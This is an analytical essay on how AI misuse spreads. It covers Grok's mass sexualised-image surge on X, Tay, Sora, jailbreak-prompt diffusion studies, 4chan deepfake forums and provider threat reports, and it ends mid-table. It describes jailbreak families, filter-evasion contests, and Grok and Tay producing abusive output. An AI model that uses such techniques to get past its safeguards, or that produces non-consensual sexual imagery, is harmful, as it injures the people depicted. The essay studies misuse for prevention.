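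Musk also kept signalling approval. On 2 January, while the first governments were protesting, he replied to edited bikini pictures with laughing emojis. Users could infer that X wouldn't punish them for making such pictures. In Granovetter's terms, his approval lowered the threshold of everyone watching, whereas an ordinary user's post only adds one to the number of people already acting.

Free access mattered too. The lawyer Carrie Goldberg told Bloomberg that Grok made abuse so easy because it was free and linked to a built-in distribution system. X's restriction of 8 January partly separated these two factors, because it ended free access in the public threads but left the threads as visible as before. The number of images then fell significantly. Free access had evidently caused a good part of the surge, although there were also fewer new examples to copy once most users had lost access.

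Safeguards are the hardest to compare across companies. CIR notes that ChatGPT and Google's image tool Nano Banana, which have stricter filters, "have been far less visibly abused at scale". The filters surely help, as ChatGPT declined to put real people into sexualised clothing when Bloomberg tested it. But people mostly use both tools in private, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the filters.

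Payment for attention is another cause of misuse specific to public platforms. X pays subscribers according to the attention their posts get, and The Quint argues that this gave some users a financial reason to post ever more shocking pictures. Nobody can earn money this way in a private chat. Misuse motivated by these payouts doesn't require imitating other users, but it depends completely on having an audience.

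The combined evidence makes it likely that copying enlarged the surge, but it doesn't show by how much. Weak safeguards also seem to have been necessary, since users would have had nothing to copy if Grok had kept refusing. The endorsement probably brought in more people on a single day than any thread could.

### Small audiences and a few very large ones

Copying could matter only if people saw Grok's posts, and the best data on its audience suggest that hardly anyone did. The median of 44 impressions that Bobek and colleagues found in spring 2025 may include the requester's own. *@GrokSet* compares Grok with people in the same conversations, so that lively threads don't distort the result, and finds that Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer direct replies. In the spring sample, 77% of users called on Grok only once.

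The posts under which people summoned Grok had about 1.2 million impressions each, calculated from averages that Bobek and colleagues give. A few enormous posts heavily skew that figure, but it means that Grok's replies were often one tap below something a great many people were reading. The users who summoned Grok tended to arrive late, a median of about five hours after a thread began, when many readers had already left.

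A small calculation with invented numbers shows how rare successes could still drive the spread. Suppose Grok answers 10,000 abusive requests. Of these answers, 9,990 get 44 views each and ten get 500,000 views each:

9,990 × 44 = 439,560 views

10 × 500,000 = 5,000,000 views

The ten popular answers are 0.1% of all answers and account for 92% of the views. The median is still 44 views per answer, but the average is 544.

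Growth depends on the average, because a trend sustains itself only if each request leads, on average, to at least one new request. With 544 views per answer, one view in 544 would have to lead to a copied request. With only 44 views per answer, it would have to be one in 44, which seems implausibly high for something most people find repugnant. The required rate is lower if each newcomer makes several requests. In Bouchaud's sample, 8,500 users had asked for 20,000 images, or about 2.4 each. At that rate, with 544 views per answer, one new user per 1,280 views would be enough.

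Below that level, copying can't sustain a trend, but it still adds to whatever started it. In the model of mass killings, for example, each one incites fewer than one more on average. Similarly, a celebrity's post or a new feature would produce a wave that copying makes larger and longer, but that fades once the outside push stops.

View counts for Grok's replies also leave out people who came across the pictures in other ways. People shared screenshots, and newspapers around the world described the requests in early January, often quoting them. Grok's profile on X had a tab where anyone could browse the images it had posted, and Copyleaks used this tab for its count. Someone who had heard about the trend could find hundreds of examples there. So a technique can reach many people even when nearly every post showing it gets very few views.

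These audience figures all predate the surge, and only 0.4% of requests in the spring sample were harassment, so the typical abusive reply in January may have had many more than 44 views. X has the view counts for all 4.4 million images and could settle this quickly.

### Tay, where the audience was the reward

An older example of public misuse is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay had no image tool, and its owner did not join in the misuse. It wrote in the style of a young American, and anyone could message it and read its answers. Within about 16 hours it had posted some 96,000 tweets, including racist and antisemitic ones, and Microsoft took it offline. Users of the forum 4chan had encouraged each other to provoke it. Many of the worst tweets came from a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to say, so anyone who saw one such exchange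 knew how to do the same.

Two days after Tay's launch, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack in which some users exploited a weakness the company had overlooked. A coordinated attack differs somewhat from misuse that spreads from bystander to bystander, because people who arrive from a forum with instructions would come even if Tay's earlier conversations were hidden from them.

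Tay's attackers would have had much less reason to come if its answers had been private. The fun was in getting a Microsoft account to repeat an insult in front of everyone. The audience was their reward, whereas most theories of diffusion treat visibility as a way of learning from others. The same must be true of some of the men who used Grok to humiliate women under the women's own photos. To the extent that people misuse AI for an audience, making interactions private would reduce misuse even if nobody copied anyone else.

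Being public doesn't seem to be enough to make a chatbot fail as Tay did. Microsoft had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since 2014, partly on the public network Weibo. When Tay launched, XiaoIce had about 40 million users and had caused no comparable scandal. The comparison is rough, because Chinese users and censors create a very different environment from Twitter's. Still, it suggests that such a failure also requires an exploitable weakness and a group that wants to exploit it.

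Tay also shows how fast a company can act on public misuse, since Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. X took until 8 January to restrict a trend that was already obvious on 31 December. In August 2025, the AI watchdog group the Midas Project and others had warned xAI that its image generator was close to being a tool for undressing people. Tay was an experiment that Microsoft could switch off without losing much. X had more to lose, as its head of product posted on 6 January that engagement was the highest in the platform's history, without mentioning the images. A provider will patch a public technique early only if it wants to stop the misuse, and the diffusion models with a fixed patch date assume that it does.

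### Sora, where copying was a built-in feature

Grok's examples were mostly buried in threads, while OpenAI's video app Sora put examples directly in front of people. OpenAI launched the app with its Sora 2 model at the end of September 2025. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) describes the app as a social network for AI-made videos, with a vertical feed of ten-second clips that users could like, comment on and remix. To remix someone else's video, a user asked for a changed version and didn't need to work out how its maker had worded the original request.

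Misuse was publicly visible on Sora from the start, but as far as the public record shows, nothing like the surge on X followed. The app was open by invitation only, but it reached a million downloads within five days, according to *Dream machine* (2026). Violent and racist videos appeared in the first week, and the Guardian's report on them quoted a complaint that "the guardrails are not real". If easy copying and a large audience were sufficient for misuse to spread, it should have spread faster on Sora than anywhere else.

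The main difference was probably the treatment of real people. Sora users needed a living person's permission to put them in a video, which the person gave by recording their own likeness and choosing who could use it. The rule was far from perfect, but it meant that a stranger couldn't simply tap on a woman's photo and change her clothes. Attempts to do so would usually have failed, leaving nothing in the feed for others to copy.

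Sora's consent rule did not at first cover historical figures, and users made many disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In mid-October 2025, about two weeks after the launch, OpenAI paused videos of him at his estate's request and said that the estates of other public figures could ask for the same. It also promised stronger protection for living people after the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness appeared in videos without his consent. The people affected could complain quickly because the videos were public. If the videos had been private, King's estate might not have learned of them for months, if ever.

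This makes Sora a reasonable counterexample to the idea that a public feed inevitably leads to abuse, though the comparison with X isn't controlled. Making a video takes longer than editing a photo, invitations kept Sora's early audience smaller than X's, and OpenAI decided what the feed showed. Sora's users may also have differed from X's. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), which examined comments in the app, found users asking each other for likes and tags even when such features didn't work on Sora, a habit they had evidently brought from other social networks. People can bring habits of abuse in the same way, so their behavior on a new public platform may depend as much on the platforms they used before as on what they see there.

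Sora might have allowed a better test than Grok. OpenAI offered the same model through the app and through a programming interface, where users don't see each other's videos. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* points out that this helps to separate the model's behaviour from product decisions. Researchers could have studied misuse the same way by comparing what people asked for in the app and through the interface, although developers and teenagers using the app would want different things anyway. Remixes would also have helped because they record which video came from which. On X, researchers can only guess at that from similar wording.

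That opportunity has largely gone. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that downloads had fallen by 45% by January, and Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* reported that the app had dropped out of the top 100 in the American App Store. OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026. AP (2026) recalled Hollywood's alarm about the app, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI attributed the closure to growing demand for computing power and a shift of the research team towards robotics. There is no sign that misuse led to the decision. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April, and the API's end date is 24 September. OpenAI plans to delete the data permanently after giving users a last chance to export their videos, and the record of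 who remixed whom will presumably be deleted too.

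## How techniques for private tools circulate in forums and chat groups

Techniques for misusing AI in private chats spread when people post them in semi-public channels such as Reddit forums, Discord servers and 4chan threads. The posts are dated, so researchers can follow a technique from one place to another, but they can't see how many readers then tried it in a private chat.

### Jailbreak prompts in 2023

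The first systematic study, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared during ChatGPT's first year, from December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites that collect prompts, and two existing datasets. A Discord server is a separate chat community that people join through an invitation link.

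Many of the prompts were variants of one another. To group them, the researchers counted the single-character changes needed to turn one prompt into another, linked the prompts that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into 131 families.

Most families of prompts hardly spread. About 91% contained fewer than nine prompts, and on average these appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the prompts that work and drop the rest, as players did in Tensor Trust. That is plausible, but a family with more prompts will nearly always cover more sources and more days, whatever the reason for its size.

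Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the collection websites 23 days later on average. The earliest large family, which the researchers call "Basic", appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023 and on other forums and Discord servers about a month later. The 23-day average measures the gap between first sightings on two kinds of site, and someone who read the original post could have copied the prompt within a minute. The average is therefore not directly comparable with the figure for Tensor Trust, where most reuse of successful attacks happened within a day.

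The sources of new jailbreaks also shifted during the year. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of them, and two of the large jailbreak families appeared only on a single website.

Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active refined and posted 36 of them on three Discord servers over 250 days.

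One family of prompts, "Anarchy", began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord comments in which members asked others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The delay may therefore have been deliberate.

The researchers chose the Discord servers from the 20 with the most members in a public directory, so the sample misses more secretive groups. A prompt could also have circulated for weeks on 4chan or in private messages before its first recorded appearance. A family of prompts that never left its original server has no delay to measure, which makes the average delay look shorter than it would if every family eventually spread.

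### Votes and first sightings

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, tried to track the popularity of individual jailbreaks on JailbreakChat, one of the three websites in the earlier study. Users voted prompts up or down, and the site listed the highest-scoring ones first. From 188 archived copies of the site between February and December 2023, the researchers recovered the votes for 76 jailbreaks that could be used with any harmful request.

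The votes suggest that different prompts were most popular at different times. But votes don't measure use, so Piet and colleagues simulated it. They assumed that a novice's chance of choosing a prompt is proportional to its net votes, and that an experienced user's chance is proportional to how fast the prompt is gaining votes. Suppose prompt A has 300 net votes and gains one a day, while prompt B has 100 and gains nine a day. Novices would choose B 25% of the time and experienced users 90% of the time. Each type makes half of the choices, so B would account for 57.5% of the simulated use.

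The researchers treated the day a prompt's votes peaked as the day it first appeared, and discarded the earlier votes. This was reasonable for testing software that detects jailbreaks, but it is little help in studying how a technique spreads, because the earlier votes would show people taking it up. According to Shen and colleagues, the site also stopped updating after May 2023. Some techniques that seem to arrive later in the year may be old ones that were still collecting votes.

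Piet and colleagues also rechecked 2,674 entries from the earlier jailbreak collection and confirmed about 900 as general-purpose jailbreaks. Many of the others were long role-play stories written to get one particular kind of sexual content. These can also be misuse, but they are less useful to other people.

A more recent study, *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025), monitored Reddit, Discord, the code-sharing site GitHub, X and security forums from January to May 2025 and collected 198 techniques after removing duplicates. The table compares where the two teams found their material.

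| Source | Shen and colleagues, 2023 | Gasmi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 33% | 43% |
| Reddit | 30% | 31% |
| Prompt-collection websites | 36% | Not monitored |
| GitHub | Not monitored | 18% |
| Security forums | Not monitored | 8% |

The second team left out the websites and added GitHub, so Discord's larger share in 2025 doesn't mean people had moved there. Gasmi and colleagues describe Discord as the place where jailbreaks start before spreading to other platforms, but their data are a single snapshot, and their diagram of a technique moving between platforms is a made-up example. They covered only English-language public forums. They monitored X, but none of the 198 techniques came from it.

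They also rated each technique's risk from 0 to 100, and none scored above 47. They infer that people keep the most dangerous techniques private. That could be true, but a sample of public forums would look the same if such techniques didn't exist.

A reader who copied a technique from a forum post in 2025 was probably much more likely to fail than one who did so in 2023, especially if the poster had used a different chatbot. In 2023, jailbreaks written for ChatGPT worked on it 69% of the time on average, and the best ones also worked on other companies' models more than 90% of the time. Gasmi and colleagues tested their 198 techniques, each in 71 altered versions, on nine commercial models and got harmful output in 2% of attempts. Only about a sixth of the alterations worked at all well on more than one company's models. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, and newer models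 have since replaced all nine.

### Requests and makers on 4chan

Sexualised images are different because many people who make them don't need to get past a company's safeguards. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studies 4chan's Adult Requests board, where people post a photo or a name and ask others for a sexual picture or video of that person. Anyone can read the board, and most users post anonymously.

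The researchers collected 3,661 threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They used software to pick out sexual images and check them for signs that AI had made them or had changed only the clothing in a real photo. They checked 200 videos by hand and found that over 98% were AI-made sexual content, so they counted all 8,203 videos. With 15,902 images, the total was 24,105 items in 41 days.

Nearly 600 items a day appeared on 4chan. Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day on X during the New Year surge, according to New York Times figures. The 4chan items were more explicit, and their count excludes anything people made and kept private. But the gap is so large that a public reply bot with weak safeguards clearly produced a far larger amount of visible abuse than the forum did.

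About 56% of the 4chan items showed people who weren't celebrities, even though Cui and colleagues counted any influencer with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity. Earlier research had put the share at 4.7%, partly because the best-known site it covered allowed only celebrities as targets. The requests are better evidence of what people wanted, and 75% of the 16,876 requests concerned non-celebrities, presumably often women whom the requester knew.

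Most of the items came from models that people can run on their own machines. Among the fully AI-made images, 42% came from the Stable Diffusion family and another 15% from Flux, and a single open model, Wan, produced two thirds of the videos. These figures are based on a commercial detector's estimates of which model made each file. They exclude photos with only the clothing changed, because the detector often misclassified those as real.

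Cui and colleagues identified 61 named users who each posted at least five items. Together they posted 4,981 items, about a fifth of the total, and the most active user posted 780, or 19 a day. The rest came from anonymous posters and from named users who posted fewer than five items. Some of the anonymous posters may have been among these 61 users, so it is unknown how concentrated production was.

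Requests peaked when the busiest maker opened a new thread. His presence may have prompted new requests, or people who already wanted a picture may have waited for him. Either way, someone who asks a forum for a picture can get it without learning how to make it, and one skilled maker can serve hundreds of people. By contrast, everyone who saw a picture in Grok's replies could also see how to ask for one.

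Pictures of private individuals rarely left the thread where someone had posted them, so the woman in a picture may never find out about it, and neither may anyone who would report it. Pictures of famous people spread further, and images of one celebrity appeared in 38 threads.

### How newcomers learn

Of the 61 named makers, 17 also gave practical advice, and some threads linked to step-by-step guides for people with no background in machine learning. Cui and colleagues conclude that the makers train their own successors, but did not track whether any readers went on to make pictures.

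*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts from a long-running series of threads on another 4chan board between June and November 2025. Over 95% of the posts were anonymous, so the researchers could track only the 391 people who used a name. Of these, 172 posted AI-made sexual images, and 71 of those had first taken part in some other way, usually by chatting. Forty of the 71 had interacted with an "educator", the researchers' term for someone who shares tools or answers technical questions, before posting their first image. In one exchange, a user asked for a guide, received it from another user and later posted his first picture.

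This is the closest thing to direct evidence that private techniques spread through teaching, but it lacks a comparison with the named users who never made a picture. If they had talked to educators just as often, the 40 cases would be little evidence that teaching spread the techniques. People who have already decided to make pictures are also more likely to ask for help. Medeiros and colleagues call the share (56%) a possible lower bound because they couldn't see who had learned before June, but that doesn't solve either problem.

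People whose requests for pictures go unanswered may also learn to make them. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests got a picture in reply, and suggest that the other requesters had a reason to learn the technique or pay for an app. Cui and colleagues found a response to 23% of requests on the Adult Requests board. That board exists for requests, which probably explains part of the difference. Medeiros and colleagues also looked for direct replies, which surely missed some pictures, while Cui and colleagues searched the whole thread for a matching face. Still, most people who asked on either board seem to have got nothing.

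On Reddit, private tools spread partly because users earned rewards for recruiting others. In six forums about sexual AI content, Medeiros and colleagues found 1,543 people who mentioned a commercial undressing app, and two thirds of them posted a referral link. Some apps gave users free credits when a new customer arrived through their link. People who posted such links did so only 2.4 times on average, so the advertising came from many occasional users. One post collected more than 380 replies containing links.

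In October 2025, the most mentioned app reserved the right to cancel these rewards. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and most of the rest were complaints about lost credits. The timing suggests that many users had recommended the app to earn credits. A researcher who saw only the links spreading between users might have mistaken this for imitation.

### The Taylor Swift images of January 2024

In late January 2024, AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X without the prompts that people had used to make them in private tools. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* reports that the analysis company Graphika traced the images to 4chan. For weeks, users there had held daily contests to find wording that would get past the filters of image generators, including Microsoft Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E. The Swift images appeared on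 4chan in early January, moved to the messaging app Telegram, and then reached X, where one got more than 45 million views in 17 hours.

Someone who saw that image on X learned that such pictures were possible, but not which tool or prompt had produced it. Journalists soon named the tool and published part of the prompt.

Microsoft could have found the technique earlier, because anyone could read the 4chan threads. A researcher quoted by Gizmodo said that similar images of Swift had circulated there for months. Yet according to *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, the company strengthened Designer's protections only after 404 Media had traced the images to 4chan and a Telegram channel where people used the tool. By then the pictures had been viral for about a week. The scandal over the images seems to have prompted the patch, since the technique had been public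 for much longer.

It is less certain that Designer made every image that went viral. NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media* quotes researchers who were 90% confident that the images came from diffusion models, a common type of image generator, but hadn't tried to trace their origin. The evidence linking the images to Designer comes mainly from what 404 Media and Graphika saw in the groups.

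The patch didn't end the contests' appeal. Graphika's analyst Cristina López G. told Bloomberg that the 4chan users enjoyed beating safeguards and treated each new restriction as "just another obstacle". Requests for Swift images were still appearing there on 30 January. For such users, a patch blocks one technique but prompts them to look for another. Others who only wanted a picture may have given up, but a forum doesn't record who stops asking.

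### Secrecy and how long a technique lasts

Some abusers believe that publicity ruins a technique. During the Grok surge, one complained that too many people were using Grok openly under women's posts and would "destroy grok fakes", and said it "should be done in private groups". Indicator's *Grok's mass undressing event isn't an aberration. It's the new normal* quotes the remark from a 404 Media report on Telegram users who traded tips. The Discord members who asked each other not to publish their prompts in 2023 had the same worry.

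Users also turn to private channels for reasons other than fear of a patch. Medeiros and colleagues found that long-standing 4chan members directed others to Session, an encrypted messaging app, for pictures too extreme for the public threads. One said he shared in Session groups because he thought the law didn't cover them. Long-standing members wrote 8% of the posts but 34% of those that mentioned Session, so the most committed users may be the hardest for researchers to observe. Other users lose their public forum, as when Reddit closed its ChatGPT jailbreak forum in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

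Keeping a secret gets harder as more people know it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member of a group has a 0.1% chance per day of posting a technique in public. In a group of n members, the chance that at least one of them does so on a given day is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

In a group of 20 members, the chance of a leak is about 2% a day, so the secret lasts 50 days on average. In a group of 200, the chance is about 18%, and the secret lasts five or six days. If every member uses the technique once a day, the small group gets about 1,000 uses before the leak and the large group about 1,100. Group size therefore has little effect on total use, but halving each member's daily chance of leaking the technique roughly doubles it.

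The example assumes that all members are equally careful, but people who join a large group are probably less loyal to it. Telling others also brings rewards. On 4chan, makers gained a reputation by answering requests, and some used their free pictures to advertise paid work. Members can also reveal a technique by sharing its output, as happened with the Swift images. Grok's separate app doesn't publish what it makes, but users can share links to the results. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes a WIRED investigation of about 1,200 such links. Google had indexed some of them, and others had appeared on a forum for deepfake pornography.

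It isn't clear that secrecy made techniques last longer, at least in 2023. The privately shared "Anarchy" family of prompts circulated for 159 days, from April to September, while the "Basic" family, which was on Reddit from the start, circulated for 276. The last sighting of "Anarchy" came only about two and a half weeks after it reached Reddit, as its users would have predicted if OpenAI had patched it. But these dates show when people stopped posting new versions, not when the prompts stopped working. "Anarchy" may also have continued to circulate in groups the researchers couldn't see.

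Publicity did not lead to quick patches at the time. One highly effective jailbreak had been online for more than 240 days when Shen and colleagues tested it. OpenAI's November 2023 update then cut the success rate of 39 of the 55 prompts they tested to below 10%. But the researchers raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 48% to 86% by changing a tenth of the words. For most of that year, someone who published a jailbreak on Reddit could expect it to keep working for months, so users who kept theirs secret may have gained little.

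A company may keep records of private chats, so techniques hidden from the public may still be visible to the provider. Tests by Piet and colleagues suggest how useful such records could be for detecting jailbreaks. A detector trained only on the first month of jailbreaks missed about 4% of later ones. When the researchers retrained it every week on its own judgements, with no further human labelling, it missed 0.3%. In both cases it wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand. The retrained detector could keep up because new jailbreaks mostly resembled older ones. But all the jailbreaks in the test came from places where researchers could find them. A technique that a closed group developed separately might look different enough to escape detection.

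Records don't help when people run a model on their own machines. Secrecy protects these users from the police and their victims, but they don't need it to keep a technique working. Cui and colleagues found links to 1,451 models adapted for sexual content, nearly all of them stored in one public archive. Of the models in that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once, but people could still download them. These techniques can circulate openly for years without being patched, whereas people who abuse a hosted tool such as Grok have a reason to keep theirs secret.

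## Surveys and company reports on misuse in private

Forum studies miss people who misuse an AI tool in private and never post about it. To learn about them, researchers have to ask them, rely on what providers find in their own records, or examine the few outputs that outsiders see.

### How young people found the tools

The most detailed survey is Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 across the United States in September and October 2024. Only 24 of them, or 2%, said they had used technology to make a deepfake nude of someone else. Thorn asked these 24 how they had learned about the tools and let them choose more than one answer.

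| How they learned of the tool | Share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 71% | 51% to 85% |
| Search engine | 53% | 34% to 71% |
| Someone shared a direct link | 25% | 12% to 45% |

The intervals account only for the small sample, and they are too wide to show whether social media mattered more than search engines. About 70% of the 24 people had downloaded the tool from an app store, so most apparently didn't need a friend or a secretive forum to find one.

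The survey is less informative about imitation. The answer "social media" could refer to an advertisement, a news story or a picture made by another user, and only the picture would be exposure to someone else's misuse. Friends can also influence people who already know about a tool. One 18-year-old said she had made a deepfake because someone dared her to.

The survey took place about five months before Grok began replying publicly on X, so it describes how people found these tools when nearly all of them were private. It could serve as a baseline if someone repeated it with the same questions.

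The 2% is probably too low. About 80% of respondents thought it was illegal for a minor to make such an image of another minor, which gave the makers a good reason to lie. Thorn also recruited the under-18s through their parents or other caregivers, and some may have worried that these adults would see their answers, although the survey was anonymous. Three times as many respondents (6%) said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. This gap could exist even if no makers lied, because one person can target several others and some makers will have been older than 20.

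False admissions are also a problem, especially when the true share is small. If 1% of the people who had never made a deepfake ticked "yes" by mistake or as a joke, they would account for about 12 of the 24 people who said yes. Some respondents named ordinary image editors such as Photoshop, so a few may have altered pictures by hand.

A much larger survey would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but not the error from dishonest answers. With 12,000 respondents and the same 2% rate, there would be about 240 makers, and the interval for social media would narrow to roughly 65% to 77%.

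Thorn's more recent *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* (2026) reports that nearly half of teenagers had experienced some type of sexual interaction online. That figure combines deepfake nudes with extortion and the sharing of real nude pictures, so it is little help in estimating how many teenagers made deepfakes.

### The cases that companies publish

AI providers can read what users typed, so they don't have to rely on users admitting misuse. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. They included a Russian-speaking malware developer, fake investment firms run from Cambodia and Nigeria, and a covert Russian propaganda operation. Most of the scammers used ChatGPT to speed up work they already did, such as translating messages to their victims.

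Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into networks, steal data and write ransom notes. He may have attacked at least 17 organisations within a month.

Neither company presents a random sample. Anthropic's investigators look for "sophisticated real world cases", and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its cases "aren't typical misuse". Some investigations also start with outside information. Anthropic used public reporting to find many accounts belonging to fraudulent North Korean IT workers, then found more with the help of other organisations. Without that reporting, the company might have taken longer to notice these workers in its own records.

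OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much the case studies leave out. The company says people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. If both statements are right, scammers use it at least several hundred thousand times a month. One network can send thousands of requests, so this doesn't imply hundreds of thousands of scammers. Still, the case studies cover only 40 networks of all kinds over 20 months, so they can't show what the typical scammer does.

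Anthropic's 2026 report covers cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's answers). It doesn't cover sexualised images, which dominate the evidence on public misuse. Comparing these reports with the counts of Grok's images would therefore mean comparing different kinds of misuse, as well as private and public interactions.

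A provider's records also cover only its own product. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam whose operators seemed to be talking to hundreds of targets at once and making thousands of dollars a day. One of them gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. But the estimates of targets and income come mainly from what the scammers typed, and OpenAI couldn't verify them.

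In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. If the user hadn't made those later requests, OpenAI's records would have shown the refusal but no sign that the campaign took place.

An AI provider can even be wrong about who the user is. Anthropic found that data thieves had stolen a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Until someone noticed, the thieves' requests would have looked like those of a paying customer.

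### Whether the actors copied one another

Anthropic's 2026 report contains the strongest claim that a private technique has spread. In November 2025, the company reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out largely autonomous attacks. Ten months later, it wrote that this method had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals.

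Attackers could have learned the method from each other or read about it in Anthropic's report. Anthropic points out that anyone can download software that automates much of the same work. Some attackers may have arrived at the method independently as the models improved.

Better detection can also make misuse appear to spread. After the extortion case in 2025, Anthropic began building a classifier to find similar activity. If there were 100 such operations every six months, and the share the company detected rose from 5% to 20%, it would find 5 in one half-year and 20 in the next, even though nothing had changed among the attackers. It would probably also find more kinds of people running them, because it was finding more operations.

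Groups can also use similar methods because they belong to the same organisation. Anthropic identified several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. Each group had its own tools, but all followed the same sequence, from harvesting passwords to extortion, and Anthropic concluded that they were part of one operation. They may have learned the sequence from colleagues rather than by watching strangers.

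OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether one influence operation copied another. An account in one suspected Chinese network posted images of the president of the Philippines that accounts from an earlier operation had also shared. OpenAI judged that this was not enough evidence to connect the two. One network may have copied the other, or the same people may have supplied the images to both.

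A few clearer signs suggest that users of private tools learn from what they see in public. The Russian-speaking malware developer's accounts posted evidence of their work to other members of a Telegram channel for criminals. Some scammers asked ChatGPT to leave out a punctuation mark that people online had long treated as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI thinks they knew about that discussion. If so, they learned from public talk about AI text rather than from another scammer.

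Some actors don't need to learn a technique. In one of Anthropic's 2025 cases, a person was selling ransomware made with AI. The buyers got the finished product, much like people who ask for pictures on 4chan.

Providers could test for copying far better than outsiders can, because they may have the text and date of each request, including requests the system refused.

### Grok's website and app

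Grok offers the closest thing to a comparison of public and private use within one product, because people can use it publicly on X or privately through its website and app. In mid-January 2026, X restricted what Grok would do in public, but not on the website or app. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok then largely ignored public requests to put women in bikinis, but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

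Outsiders could see the private output only when it appeared elsewhere, mostly through shared links such as those WIRED had examined earlier that month. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, an article by Desmarais for Euronews, reports that AI Forensics then analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January. The overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Images on X had mostly shown people in underwear or swimwear, while Grok's website and app produced full nudity and sexual acts, including in videos.

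Some private output came to light because its makers boasted about it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, said in *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) that users of a dark web forum claimed to have made sexual images of children with Grok. The foundation's analysts found criminal images that appeared to come from the tool.

When WIRED looked again in June, it went through hundreds of public links and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos made without the consent of the women shown, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The material disappeared after WIRED contacted xAI and X. Researchers told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced how often people used Grok to undress real people in images.

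AI Forensics counted any nudity or sexual activity, while WIRED's figure covered images made without consent, so the two figures don't show that the share of abusive material fell from a large majority to a minority. AI Forensics also doesn't explain in its brief how it chose the 2,000 conversations. If it started from places where people trade sexual images, a high share would be expected.

These findings also can't show how visibility affects misuse, because the weaker safeguards on Grok's website could by themselves explain the more extreme content there. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on the website that could produce adult content, including full nudity, so someone who wanted an explicit picture had a reason to go there even if he didn't care who was watching.

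More extreme content isn't necessarily more abusive. Musk has said that Grok should allow some nudity of "imaginary adult humans", and an explicit picture of an invented adult doesn't have a victim in the way a non-consensual sexualised image does. On X, by contrast, 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in AI Forensics' earlier sample were replies to other people. A bikini edit posted under a woman's own photo may well do more harm than an explicit picture of someone who doesn't exist. To compare abuse on the two surfaces, researchers would need to know how many pictures on each showed real people who hadn't consented.

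Shared links are also an unrepresentative sample of private use. Users may share the results they are proudest of, which would make private use look more extreme than it is, or keep the worst pictures to themselves, which would make it look less extreme.

Testing the surfaces directly avoids this problem. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tried Grok in the app, on the website and on X, using test accounts for ages 13 to 17. Testers who send the same requests to each surface can find out where the safeguards are weaker. They need to send many requests, though, because results can vary. Grok refused when Euronews asked it for a sexual image on 20 January, the same day AI Forensics said that people could still make such images. Testers also can't find out how often real users make these requests.

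### The size and direction of the bias

Outsiders know little about private misuse, as the case of Grok shows. The New York Times counts imply at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in the nine days from 31 December. The largest collection from Grok's website and app is the 2,000 conversations, whose dates are unclear. Even if each conversation contained one sexual image, outsiders could not estimate the private total, because nobody outside xAI knows what fraction of all such images the collection captured.

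| Fraction captured | Private total | Compared with 1.8 million on X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200,000 | One ninth |
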